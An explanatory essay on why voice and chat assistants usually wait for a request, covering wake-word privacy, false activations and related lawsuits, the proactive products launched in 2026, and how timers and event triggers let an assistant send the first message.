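# Why digital assistants rarely start a conversation, and what it would take for them to do it well

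## What it means for an assistant to start the interaction

A digital assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user who speaks or writes to it in ordinary language. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon announced Alexa and its Echo speaker in 2014, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. All three originally waited for the user. The user says a wake word (the phrase, such as "Alexa", that a voice device listens for before it treats speech as a request) or types a message, the assistant replies, and nothing more happens until the user comes back. Since 2025 several companies have released assistants that can also send the first message, sometimes about a matter the user has never raised.

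A reactive assistant does nothing until the user addresses it. A proactive assistant can decide to contact the user or begin work without a request for that particular contact or work. Almost everyone who receives such messages has agreed to them in general, by installing an app or connecting a mailbox, but has not requested the specific message.

Mixed initiative is an older research term for a design in which either the user or the system may start or redirect the interaction. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea with Eric Horvitz and James Allen. Horvitz's Lookout program picked out likely calendar events in email and left the user to confirm or correct them. Allen described dialogues in which the lead shifts between participants as needed. An assistant can share the lead in this way even if it only does so in conversations the user has started.

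People use "proactive" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers and companies apply the word to simple reminders and recommendation feeds as readily as to systems that anticipate what a person will need. They point to a stricter definition from organizational psychology, in which proactive behavior is self-initiated, future-oriented and meant to change something. That definition would probably exclude a message that only passes on a fact, such as a new departure gate. It makes sense to count such a message anyway, because it raises most of the same problems. It arrives unasked and may be wrong, unwanted or badly timed.

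### Initiative, autonomy and automation

An assistant shows initiative when it starts an interaction itself. Its autonomy is how much it does without supervision once the interaction has started. A programming agent that works through the night on one instruction has a great deal of autonomy and no initiative. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, was describing this combination when she told VentureBeat that "Most agents still need to be told what to do." The gate-change message shows initiative with little autonomy, since the software starts the exchange and does almost nothing else.

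Researchers often use one scale for both who starts an interaction and how much the system does. Abbas and colleagues describe a continuum from Isbell and Pierce that runs from the user doing everything, through systems that highlight information or suggest options, to systems that act on the user's behalf. They place the ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks, near the far end. But a person who tells that agent to plan a trip has started the interaction, however little they do afterwards. The scale is therefore a good measure of how user and system divide the work, but not of who started it. Meta's Muse, a new proactive assistant, has separate controls for the two. Users can adjust how proactive it should be and choose which apps it may use and with how much access, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

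Automation differs from proactivity because an automated system follows a procedure that somebody fixed in advance, without judging whether the occasion calls for it. A thermostat that runs on a timetable is automated, but one that learns a household's routines and adjusts the heating before anyone touches the dial makes some of its own decisions. Zargham and colleagues list this second kind as an example of a proactive system.

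### Hard cases

An assistant starts an interaction when it determines that a particular situation calls for a message. For example, it might check the traffic on the way to a user's meeting and tell the user at 2:10 to leave now. An alarm that rings at 6:30 does not count, because the user requested it the night before and chose its time and message. A calendar reminder does not count either, even if the fifteen-minute warning is a default setting, because the same rule produces it for every meeting, important or trivial.

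The traffic warning arguably follows a rule too, only a longer one, so the boundary is a matter of degree. A workable test is whether the user, knowing the settings, could have predicted when a message would come and what it would be about.

The test helps with standing instructions. "Tell me if my internet bill goes above $80" works like an alarm, except that a dollar amount triggers it instead of a time. "Keep an eye on my internet bill" leaves the assistant to judge what is worth mentioning. This second instruction gives standing permission, which is consent given in advance for a class of contacts or actions. A message sent under standing permission counts as proactive even though the user invited it.

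When a traveler asks for a hotel in Lyon and the assistant replies by asking for the dates, the assistant has taken the lead for a turn. This is mixed initiative but not proactive contact, because the assistant asks only to complete the request and the traveler is already looking at the screen.

An unrequested warning inside a requested answer is harder to classify, but it does not start an interaction. For example, a traveler asks about flights, and the assistant adds that the passport in their files expires next month. The traveler had already opened the conversation and was paying attention, so the warning interrupted nothing and needed no trigger (whatever makes a proactive assistant run, such as a time, an event or a periodic check). Chaves and Gerosa, whom Abbas and colleagues cite, would still call the warning proactive, because they treat proactivity as sharing initiative with the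 user, which includes proposing topics, and the assistant did choose this one. If the assistant went on to begin the passport renewal, that would count as starting an interaction, because nobody requested that work.

Whether a scheduled digest counts as the assistant starting the interaction depends on who picks the contents. If the user asks for the headlines from three named newspapers at seven, the digest is automation. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation", does research for personalized updates using the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. Users can steer the topics, but the system begins particular pieces of research that no one requested. Pulse therefore counts, but only barely, because it selects what to tell the user each day without assessing whether a message is worth sending that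 day.

PITCH, a research agent that Abbas and colleagues tested, has the same limit because it starts conversations on a fixed schedule. Every morning it asked 12 graduate students about their plans, and every evening it asked how the plans had gone. It fitted the evening questions to what each student had said that morning. Over 14 days the study collected 336 conversations, which matches the number of scheduled check-ins.

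The clearest case of an assistant starting an interaction is a message about something the user had not thought to ask about. Suppose a user has connected a mailbox to the assistant but given no instructions about bills. The assistant finds a forgotten plumber's invoice, unpaid and due tomorrow, and messages the user about it. The user could not have predicted the subject or timing of the message.

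### Silence, telling, asking and acting

Once a proactive assistant has found something, it faces a contact decision, which is the choice between staying silent, telling, asking and acting. With the plumber's invoice, it could stay silent, perhaps because the user usually pays on the last day. It could also tell the user that the bill is due, ask whether to pay it and wait for an answer, or act by paying it, with or without a report afterwards.

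Real tasks can string several of these together. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement about the company's proactive assistants, gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The assistant notices the sale, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. It acts on its own as far as reading the policy, then asks. (Which steps need approval is a matter for each product's rules.)

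An assistant that checks a mailbox all day should usually stay silent, an outcome that is easy to overlook because the user never sees it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a product that sends a short brief each morning, similar to Pulse, and otherwise messages the user "only when something needs your attention". To do this, the assistant must hold back nearly everything it reads during the day, and the user has no simple way to check whether it held back the right things.

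### Products in early December 2026

Users still start most interactions with assistants, both in ordinary chats and on voice devices. Google Research's 2025 paper *Sensible Agent*, which introduced a framework for assistants in augmented-reality glasses, observed that the agents of the time "predominantly rely on explicit verbal commands from users". When OpenAI released Pulse to Pro subscribers on phones on September 25, 2025, it said that using ChatGPT had always meant coming to ask a question.

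The larger change came a year later, over about six weeks. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) partly credits a startup called Instinct, whose assistant messaged users from the outset to tell them what it could do. Three bigger companies followed with products that contact users first.

| Product | Launch | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | September 8, 2026 | United States at launch; free for most uses, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month |
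| Dots (OpenAI) | September 29, 2026 | Pro subscribers at first; Plus subscribers worldwide from December 2 |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | October 21, 2026 | Research preview by waitlist, starting with US Pro and Max subscribers |

Muse has reached the public most widely. Meta (2026) said at launch that the assistant can "make suggestions unprompted". It keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when it has news or needs approval for a step. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU release on December 7.

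The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data gathered some weeks after the launch, that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and that more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. So roughly a million people used the assistant in a given week without asking it for anything. They were probably reading its suggestions, though checking on unfinished work might also count as use. Most weekly users still prompt Muse, so proactive contact has added to ordinary requests there without replacing them.

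At first, people with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots use a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn what people did with them. OpenAI tried Dots with some subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in November. On December 2 it opened them to Plus subscribers everywhere and extended availability to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It credited efficiency gains for the wider release.

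Duet has had the narrowest release of the three. Ten days after Anthropic announced it, Bonifacic (2026) was still telling readers to join the waitlist first in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. For both Duet and Dots, availability is a better guide to reach than any user count.

"Rarely" is still a fair word for how often ordinary chatbots and smart speakers start a conversation, but not for this newer class of assistants, which do so as a normal part of the service. There is little early testimony on whether people in general want this. Ortiz, who had been skeptical of agents, set up a Dot, typed nothing further, and began to receive notifications that she says amazed her. Siegler describes daily pings that remind him of a deadline buried in a message or bring up emails related to a question in a thread. Both write about technology for a living, and Siegler himself says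 that most people have no idea what to do with these assistants. He warns that too many messages, or ones that seem to know too much, will lead people to switch the assistants off.

### What a request supplies

The case for proactive contact starts from the fact that people can't ask for help with something they don't know about or have forgotten, such as an invoice. OpenAI made this argument for Pulse, saying that a service built on questions "always puts the burden on you for the next step."

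The burden has considerable benefits, though. Suppose a user remembers the plumber after all and types, one evening, "pay the plumber's invoice". The message gives the assistant a reason to run and, without any effort by the assistant, supplies five things that are otherwise hard to get.

When a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's bill, the request is evidence that the user wants help, even if it is badly phrased. The timing is also at least acceptable because the user chose it, whereas an assistant that writes first might reach the same person at a funeral. The request also indicates what the assistant may do, which is to make one payment to one plumber, not to haggle over the price or hire somebody cheaper.

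An assistant that starts the interaction may also have to read more of the user's information. When a user asks it to pay an invoice, it needs only the invoice and a means of payment, and has no reason to read the rest of the mailbox. To find forgotten invoices on its own, it has to look through many messages that are not invoices. A payment the user requests serves the user's own purpose, whereas a message the company initiates may serve the user just as well or may serve the company's interest in having the user open the app again.

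## Why voice and chat assistants wait to be asked

Voice and chat assistants both wait for a request, but for different reasons. A smart speaker's microphone picks up all nearby speech, but its maker deliberately restricts the assistant to speech that follows a wake word. A chat model computes a reply only when another program calls it, and in an ordinary chat app, only the user's message triggers that call.

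### A voice request from start to finish

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced the whole cycle on a first-generation Amazon Echo by taking control of the device's software and decrypting its traffic with Amazon's servers. For example, someone in the kitchen might ask, "Alexa, will it rain today?"

A small speech recognizer on the Echo processes sound continuously but can pick out only the wake word and "stop". One of the wake-word models took up less than 2 MB, and the recognizer used about half of the device's processor time. The recognizer scores each stretch of sound from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the wake word. The Echo accepts a score above 0.57 as a match. The threshold drops to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the Echo uploads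 nothing.

Once the recognizer accepts "Alexa", the light turns on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon. Under Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, device makers must include in the stream 500 milliseconds of sound from before the wake word. The device holds this sound in a short rolling buffer.

Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again with a more powerful recognizer. If they don't find it, they send the device a command to close the stream and turn off the light, as Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* explains. Schönherr and colleagues found that this takes one or two seconds, by which time the Echo has uploaded a second or two of sound.

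If the second check succeeds, the servers transcribe the question, generate an answer and return it as an audio file. They also signal the Echo to stop sending sound from the microphone. When the file finishes playing, the light goes off and only the small recognizer keeps running.

Apple keeps more of the process on the device. In the iOS 17 system that Apple describes, a low-power processor scans incoming sound for "Siri" or "Hey Siri" and discards sound that contains neither. A larger model on the main processor checks what remains. On a personal device such as an iPhone, another model compares the voice with samples that the owner recorded during setup. A last check tests whether the whole utterance looks like a request, such as "Siri, what time is it?", or other speech, such as "Let's go grab lunch."

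Neither cycle gives the assistant an occasion to speak first. A family could argue by the speaker for ten minutes about whether to take umbrellas, and the assistant could easily look up the forecast, but it would not detect the argument.

### The wake word as a privacy boundary

Schönherr and colleagues give privacy as the main reason for this arrangement, since sending every conversation in a home to a company's servers would be too invasive. They add that a smart speaker has too little computing power and storage to analyze all the speech itself. The wake word therefore both switches the assistant on and marks the point at which the company may begin to receive what people say. An assistant that joined the umbrella argument without being asked would have to process what people said before that point.

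A voice assistant can wake without being asked when it mistakes another sound for its wake word. Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber and played them television, news and recorded speech, using a light sensor on each speaker to detect when it woke. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related one. In 13 days' worth of English audio, they found about 100 false triggers for "Alexa" and nearly 200 for Microsoft's "Cortana", but fewer than 25 for Google's speaker and fewer than 10 for Apple's. "A lesson" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* both woke Alexa, and "a city" woke Siri.

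The second check, which runs on the servers, let through about half of the false triggers, depending on the wake word, though Microsoft's stopped all but 8 of 197. A trigger that passes both checks can easily send ten seconds or more of conversation to the company.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake, using 134 hours of Netflix shows. The worst devices averaged 0.40 false activations an hour across all the shows, or one every two and a half hours. The highest rate for a single show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeated runs, so a line of dialogue that woke a speaker once might not wake it again. The study found no evidence that the devices recorded constantly.

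Both studies used scripted speech from a loudspeaker and devices that are now old, so neither gives the rate of false wake-ups in homes today. But Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, of Samsung's American research laboratory, still call false wake-ups a persistent challenge in *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026). If a device mishears a wake word and then picks up a sensible sentence from the television, nothing in the transcript shows that nobody was addressing the device.

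The experiment shows why companies don't simply make the check stricter. After a device woke, a language model judged whether the user had meant to wake it. At one setting, the model caught only 25% of the unintended activations and wrongly blocked 11% of real requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. A stricter setting caught 55% but blocked 21% of those requests. Adding a layer that learned from users' reactions, such as saying "stop", improved the first result to 41% caught and 7% blocked. This probably overstates the improvement a little, because the test included some of the cases the layer had learned from.

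### Lawsuits over false activations

False activations have also cost the companies money. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri recorded private conversations when nobody had said "Hey Siri". A judge gave final approval on October 16, 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* reported payments of up to $20 a device, beginning in January 2026. The settlement was small next to the roughly $1.5 billion that the plaintiffs' lawyers thought Apple might owe if it lost at trial (Fortune, 2025).

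Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case while denying the allegations. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) described Google's wake word as a "privacy-preserving gate" that had allegedly failed. The proposed class includes people who only lived with a Google Assistant user, if a false activation captured what they said, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The plaintiffs asked for final approval in August 2026, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs seek final approval for $68m Google Assistant privacy settlement* (2026), and the court had scheduled a hearing for October 1.

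Amazon has instead fought its case, in which the plaintiffs objected to false activations and to the capture of a split second of sound from before the wake word. In his *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Lasnik threw out the claim that Amazon had deceived its customers. He found that the company had disclosed that devices might wake by accident, as Top Class Actions (2026) reported. Courthouse News reported that he let some federal wiretap claims over false activations go ahead, along with claims under Florida and Maryland law. The plaintiffs asked him in April to restore the deception claim, and Amazon opposed them in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

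The two settlements give any company a reason to be careful about a voice assistant that processes speech without a wake word, since plaintiffs have sued over a few seconds of sound collected by mistake. The settlements don't establish that Apple or Google broke the law. Amazon's partial success suggests that clear disclosure offers some protection.

### A chat request from start to finish

A chat assistant waits because its language model runs only when the user sends a message. When a user types "What should I cook tonight?", the app sends the message to the company's servers. A program there adds it to the earlier messages in the conversation to form one long text, with markers showing where each turn starts and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The program then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The language model continues the text, a word or part of a word at a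 time, until it produces a marker that ends the turn, and the computation stops.

After that, the servers that run the model move on to other people's requests, and the model does no work for this user until the next message. It can't notice that the user never came back to say how dinner went. If the user returns a week later, the program assembles the conversation again with the new message at the end, but unless it also supplies the date, nothing in the text shows that a week has passed.

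Training also teaches the model to respond to prompts rather than start conversations. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on prompts paired with good replies. They then have it write replies that people or other models score, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores mostly reflect how well a reply serves the prompt, and seldom whether a message was worth sending, because in a chat somebody is always waiting for one. A model can therefore become excellent at answering with very little practice at staying silent.

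An assistant can work for hours on one request because a program keeps calling the model until the task is done. For the assistant to start without a request, a developer has to set up another trigger for the first call, such as a timer.

### The 2024 reports that ChatGPT had messaged first

In September 2024, a year before OpenAI released Pulse, some users thought ChatGPT had begun starting conversations. A Reddit user called SentuBill opened the app and found a new conversation in which ChatGPT had asked, "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) reported the exchange and similar accounts from other users. When SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had just messaged first, it said yes. It added that the user was welcome to start the conversations instead, according to Tech.co's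 *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears*.

Laptop Mag first guessed that OpenAI was testing a new feature on a few users. OpenAI then told the magazine that it had fixed a bug. The company said the model had tried to answer a message that had failed to send correctly and looked empty. ChatGPT had either given a generic response or drawn on its memory, a store of facts from the user's earlier chats.

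This explanation fits how chat requests work. If the server receives an empty message, it can still start the assistant's turn, and the model will generate something. With no question to answer, it is likely to ask a friendly question based on a stored fact about starting high school. ChatGPT's confirmation that it had messaged first is not evidence that it did, because the model had only the text of the conversation, in which its message came first, and no record of what had triggered the request.

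OpenAI's statement to Laptop Mag didn't explain where the blank message came from, but it describes a failed request rather than a decision to contact anyone. The incident also shows that the model itself is only a small obstacle to an assistant sending the first message.

### Cost, context, shared rooms and annoyance

Assistants also wait to be asked because running them unprompted costs money. An assistant that checks a mailbox every five minutes runs 288 times a day. If two of those checks find something worth mentioning, the company still pays for the 286 that don't.

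Altman's explanation to Ortiz for the limited launch of Dots suggests that cost affected who got a proactive assistant and when. Cost explains much less about why smart speakers wait to be asked, since a simple rule that warned people about traffic would have been cheap to run.

An assistant also needs something to say. When ChatGPT came out in 2022 it had no access to a user's mailbox or calendar, and it started each new conversation without any knowledge of the previous ones. A message from it could hardly have been more specific than "How are you?" The question about high school was unsettling because it was specific, and ChatGPT could ask it only because OpenAI had by then added memory. Pulse's app connections can supply more context, but Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* noted that they are off until the user switches them on. (How much an assistant should be able to read is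 a separate question.)

People in a shared room also talk to each other, so a voice assistant has to tell which remarks are meant for it. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a small program that tries to do this on the device itself. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% under normal conditions and 7.8% with a television on, and it missed about 16% of the speech addressed to the device. Adding a camera made it considerably more accurate, but many people would object more to a camera in the living room than to a microphone.

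The assistant's own speech is also a problem. A phone notification can wait, and usually only the phone's owner reads it. If a kitchen speaker announces that somebody's test results have arrived, everyone in the kitchen hears it. To avoid this, the speaker would need to know who is in the room and what each person is allowed to hear. Companies designed smart speakers for visitors as well as owners, and Schönherr and colleagues note that anyone who says the wake word can activate one. A stored voice profile lets the speaker withhold personal results from a guest who asks a question, but it can't identify a guest who stays silent.

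Finally, companies worry about annoying people. Axios mentioned Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft's Office Assistant notorious for offering unwanted help, and wrote that "Nobody wants to be bugged by a bot." A few months before Pulse, Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalization team, told Axios that making ChatGPT helpful rather than annoying was OpenAI's "north star", though he was talking about its memory.

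The fear is reasonable, and it probably makes companies more cautious than users' interests alone would. Users blame the assistant when it sends a silly message, but they rarely think of it when they miss a deadline it could have caught.

### Google Now

Google showed in July 2012 that a widely available assistant did not have to wait for a question, when it launched Google Now as part of Android 4.1. The service used patterns in a person's searches, calendar and movements to predict what information they might need, and displayed it on cards in Google's search app. A card might show the travel time home, a nearby bus stop or the weather at an upcoming destination. From October 2012, the service could also find details of flights, hotel bookings and parcels in the user's Gmail.

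Google Now avoided most of the difficulties that kept voice assistants from speaking first. Its cards mostly stayed in the app until the user looked at them, so a bad prediction wasted only a glance and nobody else in the room heard it. Users didn't have to say a wake word or reply. The cards also covered a limited range of subjects, such as flights and parcels, where the useful facts are few and arrive in a fairly standard form, so a program could fill in a flight card without understanding the rest of the mailbox.

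Google's predictive cards still raised the privacy problem. Some early commentators observed that the predictions revealed how much Google knew about people's routines. The cards also appeared silently, so one telling someone to leave for the airport was useless if they didn't open the app in time.

The service was well received, and *Popular Science* named it the innovation of the year. Google nonetheless began to phase out the name in 2015 and replaced the cards with a feed in 2016. That feed became Discover, which suggests articles and other things to read. Also in 2016, Google introduced Google Assistant, which could hold a conversation but waited for the user to start it with "OK Google". Google thus separated unrequested information from its conversational assistant, and the 2026 products have recombined them.

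Google Now supplied simple, timely information without a request two years before Amazon announced the Echo, which is good evidence that technical limits alone don't explain why assistants wait to be asked. Google later ended Google Now, but it kept offering unrequested help in another form, so the product's end is poor evidence that people disliked such help.

### The argument for waiting

The case for a reactive assistant rests on more than the habits of the industry. It has four premises:

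1. A request is better evidence of what a person wants, and when, than anything an assistant can infer.
2. Contact that a person does not want costs them something, even if they ignore it.
3. Making a request costs very little.
4. A person who needs help will usually know it and ask.

If all four are true, an assistant that waits spares people every unwanted contact and deprives them of almost nothing.

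The first premise holds in most situations. Voice assistants still misjudge whether someone has just addressed them, and it is much harder to judge whether someone who has said nothing would like help. But there are exceptions. For example, an unpaid invoice due tomorrow is strong evidence that its recipient would want to hear about it, even if they haven't asked.

The strength of the second premise depends on how the assistant makes contact. It is a good reason for a smart speaker not to start talking during dinner, but a weak objection to a Google Now card, which people could ignore with almost no effort. It therefore supports quiet forms of contact at least as much as it supports waiting to be asked.

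The third premise is true of setting a timer but less true of a chat. Simo points out in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that a chat user has to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. Axios likewise said that not knowing how to write a prompt is one of the biggest obstacles for new users. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant can compare insurance policies won't ask it to, however easy asking is.

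The main objection to waiting targets the fourth premise. Simo writes that Pulse can help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask", which combines two different problems. A reactive assistant can largely help people who don't know how to ask by showing examples of what it does, asking for missing details, or mentioning a related service in the middle of an answer. But however good its answers are, it can't help someone who doesn't think to ask, such as a person who has forgotten the plumber, because that person never starts the conversation.

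A defender of waiting can reply that people already get reminders from plumbers, gate changes from airlines and meeting alerts from calendars, so a proactive assistant would mostly repeat them. The reply has some force, but each of these sources covers only one thing. If an airline reports that a flight is two hours late and a restaurant confirms a table for eight o'clock, an assistant with access to both messages could tell the traveler that the two plans now conflict, which neither business could do.

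A user could also give a reactive assistant a precise instruction in advance, such as "report any delay over an hour." This works for problems the user can foresee. The user then has to predict problems instead of noticing them, which is easier for a regular commuter than for someone dealing with a parent's medical bills for the first time.

The objection shows that waiting has a real downside, but not how large it is. Simo compares Pulse to the human assistants of wealthy people, who anticipate what their employers need, and mentions that the average US household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Most of those hours presumably go to tasks people already know they have to do. The figure doesn't measure how often people overlook a task, or how often an assistant would catch it. It makes sense to treat waiting as a sound default with a serious weakness,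 which matters most when a person lacks information and delay would cause serious problems.

### Technical limits and choices

Companies adopted the wake word partly because early smart speakers could not interpret all the speech around them on their own. The speakers could have sent it all to a server, but that would have been invasive. Apple's newer devices can do full speech recognition themselves, which weakens the technical reason. The privacy reason remains, because people may not want a machine to interpret their conversations even if the results never leave the house.

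A chat model runs only when the user sends a message. This is almost entirely a product decision, since any developer could also run the model on a timer. Training the model to recognize when to say nothing is harder, because developers would need examples of how people react to messages they didn't request, and products that only respond to users provide very few.

Cost is a real limit, but it keeps changing, as shown by the two months between the Pro and Plus releases of Dots. Lack of context was once mainly a technical problem, because earlier software could extract a flight number from an email but little of the email's meaning. Current models can read the whole mailbox, so how much context they have now depends largely on the access the user grants. The worry about annoying people was always a judgment about how they would react, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have now judged it differently.

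The shared room is the hardest of these problems to get around. A speaker that starts a conversation still can't reliably tell who will hear it, and its maker can't change that just by deciding to. This may be one reason the new assistants mostly send written messages to a person's phone and leave the kitchen speaker silent until someone says its name.

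## How an assistant can run and make contact without being asked

A proactive assistant needs something other than a user's message to start the model. It then has to collect information about the user's situation, decide whether to contact them, and deliver any message. It also has to keep a record of what it has sent, or it may send the same message again an hour later.

### From trigger to message

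OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a feature that runs the model at regular intervals, normally every 30 minutes. The feature is a convenient example because every part of it is visible.

When the timer goes off, OpenClaw sends the model a stored instruction formatted as a user message, so the model is still responding to a prompt, even though nobody has just typed one. The instruction is to read and follow a checklist, which might include "anything urgent in inboxes?"

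The model then collects context. It can check the mailbox or calendar through whatever tools the user has connected, and by default it also receives the conversation so far.

The contact decision needs a small trick, because a language model always writes something when it runs. OpenClaw's instruction gives the model a fixed code to write if nothing needs attention. When the code appears at the start or end of a reply, OpenClaw removes it and, if no more than 300 characters remain, sends nothing. This can go wrong. If the model writes "Your flight is two hours late" and adds the code out of habit, OpenClaw throws away the warning. A newer method avoids the problem by having the model state separately whether to notify the user and what to tell them. (How an assistant should choose between silence and contact is a harder question than how it signals the choice.)

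A separate setting controls where OpenClaw sends the results of these checks. By default, it doesn't send them to any outside app, so a new user could pay for 48 checks a day and receive no messages on their phone. The user can choose a particular app or whichever one they used last. They can also limit the checks to certain hours.

An assistant that checks every half hour and finds the same unpaid invoice each time would send 48 reminders a day if it had no memory of its earlier messages. Including the whole conversation in each run prevents this, but uses about 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). OpenClaw can instead start each run with no history, which cuts the number of tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. The model then has no record of mentioning the invoice half an hour earlier unless it saved a note elsewhere.

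### Four kinds of trigger

The choice of trigger largely determines how soon an assistant can notice something and how much it costs to run.

| Trigger | Delay | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Until the next run, often a day | Low and predictable | The information is out of date when the user needs it |
| Event from a connected app | Usually seconds or minutes | Rises with the number of events | Nothing happens if the app sends no event |
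| Periodic check | Half the interval on average | The same on quiet days as on busy ones | The assistant notices too late, or repeats itself |
| Continuous audio or video | Seconds, for anything it can see or hear | Highest, unless a cheaper program filters the input | The assistant misreads the situation or interrupts |

A fixed schedule and a periodic check both use a timer. A scheduled run produces something each time, such as a morning digest, while a periodic check looks for a reason to contact the user and should usually find none.

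### Fixed schedules and ChatGPT Pulse

Pulse did its research overnight and showed the results in the morning as a set of cards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, users had to request a particular topic before 10 p.m. to see it the next day, and even then it might not arrive on time. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it.

*ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes cards that OpenAI's staff showed to Platformer. They covered Halloween costumes, sightseeing in Arizona and pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where someone had a dinner planned. These subjects suit a nightly run because the research can take hours and a suggestion for a trip next month is just as useful in the morning.

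At launch, OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already completed. A later run would have helped if the user finished the project after the overnight research. But if they finished it without leaving any sign in their chats or connected apps, no trigger would help, because Pulse would still lack the necessary context. OpenAI's remedy was user feedback. College students who tried Pulse early told the company that they began to find it useful once they said what they wanted to see.

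When it launched Pulse, OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to deliver help during the day, such as a quick check before a meeting. It has since retired Pulse and directed users to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which carry out instructions at set times. The company said it learned from Pulse that proactive help works best when it is personal, leads to action and lets the user steer. People who liked Pulse's cards can ask ChatGPT for a daily briefing based on their chats and emails. ChatGPT chooses the contents, but the user has to set up the schedule.

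Some schedules are set up without the user asking, though. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly update. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives this explanation for people who ask why they received an update they hadn't created.

Anthropic pairs Duet's morning brief with monitoring during the day. This makes sense because the brief can include everything that can wait until morning, so daytime messages can be rare.

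### Events from connected apps

An event trigger runs the model only when another service notifies ChatGPT's servers that something has happened. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists three kinds of supported event: a new Gmail message, a new message in a channel on Slack (a workplace chat service), and activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to software).

To set one up, a user describes the event and what ChatGPT should do about it, then reviews a trigger, a condition and an instruction. For Gmail, the condition can be a particular sender or a word in the subject line. A narrow condition keeps the number of runs down, which matters because OpenAI limits each user to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day. It may group several events into one run, but if the condition is too broad, newsletters could still use up the hour's runs just before an urgent message arrives.

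The main weakness of relying on events is that many important things don't produce one. If a client never answers a quotation, no new email arrives to start a run, so somebody has to check the sent messages a week later and notice that no reply came. Similarly, OpenAI says that a Dot can watch for apartments that match a user's budget, but unless every listings site sends alerts, the Dot has to keep checking the sites that don't.

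An event trigger can also stop working without the user noticing, since a working trigger also sends no message when it finds nothing. If the app loses its connection, or a task is waiting for the user to approve something, later events may produce no message.

### Periodic checks

A periodic check can find an unanswered quotation because it looks at the current state of things rather than waiting for a change, but it finds problems with a delay. If an assistant checks every 30 minutes, it will notice a new problem 15 minutes late on average and 30 minutes late at worst. In practice the delay can be longer, since OpenClaw postpones a check while certain other jobs are running.

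Frequent checks also use a lot of tokens. At 100,000 tokens a run, OpenClaw's default schedule would process 4.8 million tokens a day, mostly to find that nothing needs attention. Leaving out the conversation history reduces the total to between 96,000 and 240,000. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI lets paying users run a recurring task at most once an hour, and a run can count against their allowance even if it posts no update.

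Some simple measures save money. OpenClaw skips a run if the checklist file exists but is empty, and it lets users give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar. If no item is due, the model doesn't run. Users can also assign the checks to a cheaper model, though it may be worse at recognizing what matters.

Another drawback is that a model told to look for something useful may produce something even when it finds nothing useful. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, which documents a similar feature in another assistant, describes a "don't-invent-work guard". The program adds an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The assistant can still invent work, because the guard is only another instruction, which the model may not follow.

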